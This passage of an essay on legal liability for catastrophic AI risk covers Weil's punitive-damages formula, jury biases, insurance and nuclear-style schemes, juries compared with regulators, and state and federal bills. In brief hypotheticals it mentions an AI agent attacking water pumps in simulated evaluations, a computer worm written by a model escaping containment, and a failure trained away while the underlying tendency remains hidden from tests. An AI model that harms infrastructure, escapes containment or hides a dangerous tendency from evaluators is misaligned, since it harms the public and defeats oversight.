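Someone must also decide which disasters count as uninsurable. Weil's paper put the threshold at $1 trillion, which would exclude a $100 billion water failure from N. In the interview, he preferred to start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that showed it could buy more cover.

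### Where each number would come from

Juries already estimate CP, the plaintiff's own loss. The main danger is that anger at the developer will inflate their estimate, since mock jurors tend to award more compensation when the defendant behaved worse. That would also make the punitive damages too high, because the formula uses CP to calculate them.

Weil defines CT as the *expected* compensable harm, but then describes the task as estimating how much harm the system has actually done. Suppose the developer's system had a 5% chance of causing the $10 million of compensable harm, and N is $1 million. If the jury uses the actual harm, the developer pays $1 million in punitive damages 5% of the time, or $50,000 on average, which is a twentieth of the risk it created. If the jury uses the expected harm, which is $500,000, the punitive damages are $20 million, and the average payment is the correct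 $1 million.

The second method gives the right incentive, but jurors would have to estimate how likely the small accident was before it happened. Hindsight bias would probably raise that estimate, which here would lower the award rather than raise it as usual. A jury that put the chance at 10% instead of 5% would award $10 million instead of $20 million.

Expert witnesses would supply the probabilities in N. Weil hopes they will use model evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do and tends to do. For each route to a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the probability that the system is capable of taking it, then the probability that it would do so if capable. If those were 10% and 1 in 1,000, the chance of catastrophe by that route would be 1 in 10,000. Weil describes the sum over the tested routes as a lower bound, because there may be untested ones.

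Evaluations may leave a wide range of possible answers. If the agent never attacks the pumps in 3,000 simulated runs, the 95% upper limit on its attack rate is about 1 in 1,000, but the true rate could be close to zero. The plaintiff's expert could defend the upper limit while the developer's expert defends a figure thousands of times smaller.

The developer may also have avoided running the tests for fear of lawsuits, as Ramakrishnan warns. Weil's definition of N partly addresses this, since it covers information the developer should have had as well as information it had.

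N is supposed to be the risk that a reasonable developer would have estimated when it trained or deployed the system. Weil would let evaluators use the accident to choose which routes to study, but not to raise the probabilities of those routes. The drawbridge experiment suggests that jurors would find this difficult and would set awards too high. That evidence is indirect, because participants weren't asked about a larger accident than the one that had happened.

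Research on very small probabilities suggests that jurors could err in either direction. Jurors who rounded 1 in 100,000 down to zero would award no punitive damages, and those who rounded it up to 1% would award 1,000 times too much. Awards would be erratic unless the experts agreed closely enough for jurors to adopt their number.

Participants in the railroad and landslide experiments responded too weakly to the size of the loss. Jurors may do the same and award similar sums for the risk of a $100 billion disaster and a $10 trillion one, which would make awards too low for the worst catastrophes. However, the participants were judging blame, and jurors who have to name an amount might anchor on the trillions.

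Jurors may also be reluctant to punish a near miss, as participants were when Garmess hurt nobody. But the victims of a deceptive clinical trial would have been hurt, and jurors' outrage at their treatment could increase the award.

No study has asked lay people to estimate an elasticity. Most mock jurors failed at a punitive damages formula that needed only a division and a subtraction. To estimate an elasticity, jurors would also have to connect a precaution with the harm it would have prevented, and Dixon's participants apparently did not make that connection.

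If one jury heard every claim, a mistake about the elasticities would only give some plaintiffs too much and others too little. With separate juries, the total could also be wrong, because each plaintiff's lawyer would argue that their client's injury was more closely related to the catastrophe than most. If every jury accepted a ratio EP / EA of 2, the developer would pay twice N.

### Does it matter if juries are inaccurate?

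Weil told AXRP that he worries less about inaccurate juries than about other ways the plan could fail. Developers respond to the amount they expect to pay, so he thinks juries can be "noisily" wrong as long as they aren't biased in one direction.

That is correct if the errors average out in dollars, but juries estimating tiny probabilities are more likely to be wrong by a multiple. Suppose the right award is $10 million, and juries are equally likely to be ten times too low or ten times too high. Half award $1 million and half award $100 million, so the developer expects to pay $50.5 million, about five times too much, even though juries are no more likely to guess high than low.

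Legal limits would distort the average in the opposite direction, since courts cut very high awards and seldom raise low ones. The restaurant owner's punitive damages would reach the 9:1 ratio from *State Farm* once the probability of a national failure was about 1 in 1,850. Above that probability, the limit would protect developers more as the risk they had taken increased. If the true probability was 1 in 100, the limit would hold the total for all plaintiffs to $90 million, against an expected harm of $1 billion.

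Besides limiting the ratio, due process bars punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit. The Supreme Court applied this ban again in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), and it would cover nearly all of N. Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, but Weil wants them available when a developer was merely negligent, or even when it took reasonable care and is strictly liable.

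Weil concedes that courts are unlikely to make these changes on their own. He argues that the case for deterrence doesn't depend on malice, and that a state legislature could remove the malice requirement. A statute would also warn developers in advance, which might satisfy part of the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice. It would not clearly overcome the objection about harm to outsiders.

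Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the plan would work even if it were lawful. He expects courts to improvise their estimates, which would vary widely and miss information that developers and other experts have. He argues that the signal to developers would be so unclear that they might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

Trout also thinks that suitable small accidents may be hard to find. Weil partly shares this worry. He told AXRP that the plan needs a high probability of a smaller accident before the catastrophe, though expecting one would be enough to influence developers. A developer could also train away the failure that showed up in testing and leave the underlying tendency in place. If it prevented every compensable injury that way, nobody could sue it, and it would pay nothing for N.

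Weil's main reply is that regulators also have to estimate the risk. Any rule that gives up some benefit to make AI safer depends on such an estimate, and a regulator must make it before anything has gone wrong. Weil argues that a jury will know more, because the way a system failed is evidence about the risk.

I think this reply only half succeeds. A regulator deciding whether to require a $200,000 safeguard needs to know only whether the expected harm exceeds $200,000, as in the Hand formula, while a jury setting punitive damages must estimate the amount. Weil's definition of N also makes the jury's extra knowledge less useful, because it excludes anything a reasonable developer could not have known before the accident.

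A cruder formula could limit disagreement between juries. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a checklist of dangerous features, with the damages multiplied for each feature present in the accident. If each feature tripled the damages, two juries that disagreed about one feature would reach awards that differed by a factor of three. Weil objects that the list is arbitrary and that many of the features, such as whether a system was improving itself, are matters of degree. He would welcome a simpler formula if researchers could find one that tracked the risk, and a legislature could then require juries to use it.

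### Strict liability for harm that has happened

Some bills would make developers strictly liable without asking anyone to value a catastrophe that didn't occur. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes a model law that applies only after an AI model has caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The jury would have to decide whether the model caused the harm and how much harm there was, but not how likely the harm had seemed beforehand. It might also have to decide whether a disruption to one town's water supply counts as significant.

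Weil has worked on narrower bills in Rhode Island and New York, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. The bills would make a developer strictly liable if its model did something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, provided that no user or intermediary intended or could reasonably have anticipated it. Jurors would compare the AI system's behaviour with a person's, a much more familiar task than estimating a one-in-a-million risk.

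Both approaches avoid the hardest estimate, but the developer with $5 billion would still choose the basic safety programme, because strict liability can't make it pay for the other $195 billion of damage.

### Letting insurers estimate the risk

Weil would therefore combine strict liability with compulsory insurance. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do, and the developer could not deploy it without enough insurance to cover that harm. The insurer would estimate the probability of the harm and set the premium. Unlike a juror, the insurer would lose money if its estimate was too low. The requirement would also restrain developers whose leaders don't believe in catastrophic risk, since they would have to convince an insurer to cover them.

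If a policy pays up to $10 billion and the insurer puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 1 in 10,000, the expected claim is $1 million a year. If new test results led the insurer to raise its estimate to 1 in 1,000, the expected claim would rise to $10 million a year. The developer would face the higher price when it renewed its policy, rather than after an accident and a trial.

Competition could push the price of insurance too low. If five insurers each estimate the risk, a developer that buys the cheapest policy will usually buy from the one with the lowest estimate. Insurance also weakens the developer's reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews cases in which insurers overcame this by auditing their customers, enforcing safety codes or paying for safety research, and others in which they underpriced the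 risk to win business.

Trout concludes that an insurance requirement for AI should cover only catastrophic risks and should encourage the leading developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. He would also forbid a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although he states that it did not fund the research.

Weil's plan still depends on the jury's estimate even with insurance. An insurer can price coverage for compensable harm based on the accidents it expects. But if the policy also covers punitive damages, the insurer must also predict the value juries will give N. If it expected juries to set N ten times too high, it would charge a higher premium even if it thought the catastrophe itself was very unlikely.

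Erratic awards would also make the insurance harder to sell. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) draws on standard criteria for an insurable risk, which include losses that occur at random, a limit on the largest possible loss, and a premium acceptable to both sides. An uninsurable catastrophe fails the criterion of limited loss by definition. Punitive damages that could be $100,000 or $1 billion for the same conduct might fail it too.

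### The state as insurer

For losses larger than any private policy covers, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends copying the US system for nuclear power, set up by the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. If the same figures applied to a $100 billion water failure, taxpayers would pay about $86.5 billion.

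Weil rejects that model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so it matters less that its operator doesn't face the full cost of a disaster. No one yet knows how to make a very capable AI system safe, and he wants developers to bear the extreme risks so that they have a reason to find out.

Trout's 2024 proposal would keep the government as insurer but charge developers for the risk. Nuclear operators had paid a fee based on the maximum power of each plant, which gave them no reason to run it more carefully. An AI developer would instead pay a fee for each large training run, based on the estimated probability and cost of various disasters. For a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $100 billion loss, the expected harm is $1 million, and the developer would pay about that much before training began. The government could charge the fee without waiting for a smaller accident,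 and no jury would have to estimate N.

The probabilities would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the group predicted. For example, if the experts predicted on average that 15% of them would put a risk above 1 in 10,000, and 30% did, those 30% would earn the bonus. Because developers want low fees, the government could leave out a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

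A fee depends on the probability estimate as much as a jury's award does. Moving the estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 would raise the fee from $100,000 to $1 billion. But developers would know the fee before they trained a system, and one survey would apply to all of them, so their costs wouldn't depend on which jurors heard the case. The survey could still be wrong, since honest experts can make the same mistake about an event that has never happened. Trout accepts that the scoring method needs more testing.

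## Should a jury or a regulator judge catastrophic AI risk?

Under Trout's fee, a government agency instead of a jury would estimate catastrophic risk. Both have trouble judging small chances of large losses, but they see different evidence and tend to make different mistakes.

### The escalator button

Judge Easterbrook's remarks about the escalator come from *Carroll v. Otis Elevator Co.* (1990). Shirley Carroll, a department store clerk, was hurt when somebody, probably a child, pressed an escalator's emergency stop button. The parties disputed whether Otis should have foreseen that a bright red button would attract children. The jury awarded Carroll $42,899.51, according to Senior Circuit Judge Eschbach's opinion for the federal appeals court. Easterbrook wrote separately to ask why juries should judge escalator design at all.

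As Hastie and Viscusi quote him, he reasoned that designers make the button easy to find because an unnecessary stop usually does little harm, while a person caught in the machinery can be terribly injured. Suppose a conspicuous button causes 20 falls a year, costing $40,000 each, and prevents two entanglements costing $1 million each. It does $800,000 of harm and prevents $2 million, but every lawsuit about it will come from one of the 20 falls. If Otis hid the button, the lawsuits would come from the two entanglements instead, and the plaintiffs would complain that nobody could find it, so two juries that each saw one victim could condemn both designs.

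Easterbrook thought that jurors often manage to weigh the injured person's interests against those of people who aren't in court, and that "by and large the system resolves products liability cases sensibly". But he argued that a bias remains however hard they try. This is one judge's argument rather than a measurement, but the drawbridge experiment also suggests such a bias.

The bias could discourage AI developers from using their own safeguards. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A developer that suspended an agent on a false alarm might leave a hospital without deliveries for a day. Patients harmed as a result could sue, but nobody could identify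 the people the same policy had saved from a real failure.

### When each acts, and what it sees

| | Jury | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | after an injury, often years later | before release, or during use |
| Information | company documents and sworn testimony about one accident | reports, audits and tests from many companies |
| Cases seen | one | potentially the whole industry |
| Who can influence it | the two sides' lawyers and experts | companies, politicians and a frightened public |
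| Likely errors | hindsight, anger, erratic awards | overreaction after a scare, outdated rules, favouring the industry |

A jury can get very good information, because a plaintiff's lawyer can demand internal documents and has a strong financial reason to find what the company would rather hide. Regulators seldom examine a single decision that closely. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) acknowledges that regulators also know less about the technology than the companies do.

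But a jury learns about a near miss only if someone was hurt and sued, and most viable claims settle before judgment. New state laws will inform regulators of many more near misses. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes a statute that requires large developers to send the state a summary, usually every quarter, of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. If 200 systems each have a 2% chance per year of a reportable failure, the agency can expect about four reports a year. Four small failures are enough to notice a pattern, but not to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

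A regulator's mistake can also spread further than a jury's. If a regulator approves a safety test that misses an important danger, every developer may rely on that test. Juries decide cases separately, so some of their mistakes will offset each other.

### Where regulators go wrong

Hastie and Viscusi, who wanted to take punitive damages away from juries, conceded that even the best-informed experts often manage risk badly. They cited *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) by Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice. One of Breyer's examples was a waste dump in New Hampshire that was already mostly clean. The remaining work would cost $9.3 million and raise the number of days a year on which children could safely eat small amounts of the soil from 70 to 245. No children were eating the soil, because the site was a swamp. Like the parents in Viscusi's insecticide survey, the government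 was paying extra to remove the last of a risk, but with much larger sums. However, one cleanup can't show how well regulators usually judge risk, just as one verdict can't show how well juries do, and Breyer chose his examples to make a point.

Public alarm can push agencies and legislatures into this error. Sunstein meant his theory of probability neglect to explain regulation as well as private fear, and his examples included the public reaction to abandoned waste dumps. Accidents also set the political agenda. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed an incident involving two of its models. Like jurors, they may have learned something sensible from the incident or overreacted to it, and we can't tell which from the timing alone.

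The opposite danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts are harder to capture because there are many of them across 50 states. Companies can still lobby the legislatures that write liability law. In Illinois in 2026, OpenAI backed a bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophes, while Anthropic backed one requiring public safety plans and incident reports (Fortune, 2026). Rival developers that want different rules are less likely to capture a legislature than a united industry would be, but neither company was a neutral adviser.

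Regulators and courts are both slow. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires outside audits of AI developers, but only from January 2028, and by then the companies will probably have replaced their current models several times. The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla then appealed.

A regulator has the greatest advantage over a jury before a catastrophe happens, because it can require precautions without waiting for someone to be injured and sue. After a harm has occurred, a jury's close examination of one company is more useful.

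### The argument over liability's place

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one. They see liability as a way to fill the gap until serious regulation exists, and as a supplement afterwards. In one of their examples, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm to test its abilities, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. There may have been no rule covering that test, but negligence law already requires reasonable care, so a jury could decide whether the containment was good enough.

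They doubt that juries can do much more than this about catastrophes. The developer may be unable to pay, and judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider full liability unfair. A victim may also never learn that AI was involved. If a thief uses an AI system to steal a bank customer's password, the customer sees only the missing money.

Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece, because the basic problem is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Economists often recommend a tax for such problems. A carbon tax works because each ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, whereas nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular ton. Weil thinks that with AI, by contrast, it is hard to say how much one developer's decision adds to the overall risk, but fairly easy to trace an injury to the system that caused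 it.

That is a good argument for making developers pay for injuries. It is weaker for punitive damages based on catastrophes that didn't happen, because the jury would have to estimate the same quantity that Weil thinks would make an AI risk tax difficult.

His point about research is stronger. A regulator can require only safety practices that somebody already knows, while a developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to look for better ones. That incentive works only under strict liability, because a developer can usually satisfy a negligence standard by following established practice.

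Weil also accepts that juries cannot address some dangers. Suppose Meta openly releases a model, Chinese companies learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's rushed system hurts someone. Meta's decision contributed to the harm, but no court would hold Meta liable for it. Weil therefore thinks the open release of models may need direct regulation.

Ramakrishnan, one of the three writers Weil was answering, has since proposed borrowing the malfunction doctrine from product liability law, which would send more cases to juries. A plaintiff could reach the jury without further proof that the developer had been careless if the AI system did something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, or if it plainly failed to perform as safely as people could expect. This would help plaintiffs who can't find out what happened inside the company.

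It would also invite jurors to infer carelessness from the accident. How often they would be right depends on how common careless developers are. Suppose careless developers' systems malfunction ten times as often as careful developers' do. If careless developers run half of all systems, they account for about 91% of malfunctions. If they run only 5%, they account for about 34%. Many of the judges in the falling-barrel problem overlooked this kind of background rate, and jurors would probably need an expert to point it out.

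Ramakrishnan doesn't think any change in doctrine will be enough, because liability would still discourage developers from investigating new dangers, and society depends on those developers to find them. He calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" and says government or neutral outside experts must be able to check that developers are studying the risks properly.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, uses the verdicts over the weedkiller Roundup to argue against broad liability. In 2018 a San Francisco jury awarded $289 million to Dewayne Johnson, a groundskeeper with cancer, including $250 million in punitive damages. The US Environmental Protection Agency had concluded that Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, was not likely to cause cancer in people. The courts later cut the award to about $20.5 million, but thousands of other people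 sued. An AI developer could likewise satisfy its regulator and still face ruinous claims.

The jurors in that case were choosing between expert bodies rather than simply ignoring the scientists, because the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015. Monsanto, the manufacturer, won many of the later trials, so the litigation is better evidence that juries can disagree about the same product than that they always side with the victim. It also concerned a common disease whose cause was disputed, whereas after an AI accident the cause may be clear and the dispute may be over the size of the larger danger.

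### Dividing the work

Most practical proposals divide the decision between regulators and juries. One is to make compliance with regulation a defence. Courts generally treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient, so a jury can still find a developer negligent for doing only what the rules required. If a legislature made compliance a complete defence, the jury would decide only whether the developer had complied.

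Making regulatory compliance a complete defence would work well if the regulator were well informed and its rules were up to date. But suppose a developer's tests show that an extra $300,000 safeguard would prevent $1 million of expected harm, and no rule requires it. Under ordinary negligence law the developer should install it, but a complete defence would let the developer leave it out without liability.

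The bill that OpenAI backed in Illinois, SB 3444, offered a different kind of protection. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer that met certain conditions would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. For these harms, jurors would consider what the company had consciously risked instead of what a careful company would have done. That standard could reward a developer for not investigating risks. Experts told Fortune in April that the bill was unlikely to pass.

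Viscusi proposes a safe harbour to protect sound risk analyses and so encourage companies to look for risks. Companies would use the value of a statistical life in those analyses. Jurors might still have to decide whether the analysis was honest and whether the company had followed it.

Unlike the price of a life, the probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to standardise. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would prevent a $100 billion disaster. If the developer puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $1 million and it can leave the safeguard out. At 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $10 million and the developer has to include the safeguard. A safe harbour that accepted the developer's own estimate would let it decide whether the safeguard was required, so an independent auditor would have to check the estimate.

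Another option is for the jury to decide whether a company deserves punitive damages and for a judge to set the amount. Kansas does this. Ohio tried it, but its supreme court ruled in 1994 that the practice violated the right to a jury. Judges are also susceptible to anchors and hindsight, so the benefit would come more from consistency than from better judgment. A judge must usually give reasons, can compare awards, and may handle many related cases, as Judge Schulman does with the suits against OpenAI. One judge could apply a single estimate of the catastrophic risk to every plaintiff. Under Weil's formula, that would stop separate juries from charging a developer several times for the same danger.

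No-fault schemes give juries the smallest role. Since 1988, Americans injured by common childhood vaccines have had to bring most claims first to a federal programme, where officials called special masters decide them without a jury. Claimants don't have to prove that anyone was careless, and the programme presumes that the vaccine caused any listed injury that appears within a set time. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for every disease it protects against, funds the awards. Dissatisfied claimants can still go to court, but federal law restricts what they can claim.

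The programme pays people regardless of how probable their injury had looked. But the tax is the same for safer and more dangerous vaccines, which gives manufacturers no reason to improve them, so the vaccine regulator has to provide that incentive. The nuclear system has the same division. The regulator decides in advance how safe a plant must be. After a sufficiently serious accident, operators must give up most of their usual defences, so a court would mainly decide who was hurt and how much they lost. Both schemes compensate people for harm that has happened, and neither requires a jury to put a monetary value on a disaster that was only possible.

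### State laws and federal bills in December 2026

Three states have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI models. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in certain kinds of incident. The main requirements fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins compare the three:

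| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the main duties in 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | no | no | yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, so injured people can't sue under it. The penalties are also small compared with the cost of safety. In Ramakrishnan's example, the comprehensive safety programme cost $190 million more than the basic one, far more than a $3 million fine.

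The laws may matter more for the standard they give jurors to apply. They require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat a breach of a protective statute as powerful evidence of negligence. A jury could then ask whether the developer had followed its framework, without having to estimate the chance of a disaster.

Congress has been considering whether to override these laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* analyses a narrower proposal from June 2026, the draft Great American AI Act. For three years the act would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and it would create federal duties and licensed auditors instead. It would spare laws that apply to everyone, so ordinary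 negligence claims would probably survive, while the three state laws would be the most exposed.

Two of the draft's sponsors then backed the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The jury's role would depend on whether injured people could sue for a breach of that duty and whether the override reached ordinary negligence law.

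Other bills would send more cases to court. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that if a developer was insolvent or out of reach, the business using its system might have to pay instead. That would give victims someone else to sue, but few businesses could pay for a catastrophe either. In October 2026, a House Democrat released another draft that would make it easier to sue developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports. All of these federal measures were still proposals in early December.

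The White House has relied on voluntary commitments instead. Under its Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to apply.

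A voluntary promise can still influence a verdict. Courts generally treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If the six companies adopt common controls and one ignores a control that would have prevented an accident, its lawyers will struggle to persuade a jury that it took reasonable care.

### Europe's judges

Judges will decide most claims about harm from AI products under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, because civil juries are rare in EU countries. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

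Probability matters here, but less than in an American negligence case. A judge must decide how much safety people were entitled to expect. A developer can usually escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but a judge who knows about the accident may find that hard to believe.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so the restaurant owner could not use it to recover a day's lost trade. It also provides no punitive damages for a national failure that never happened. The EU deals with that danger through its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks under European Commission supervision.
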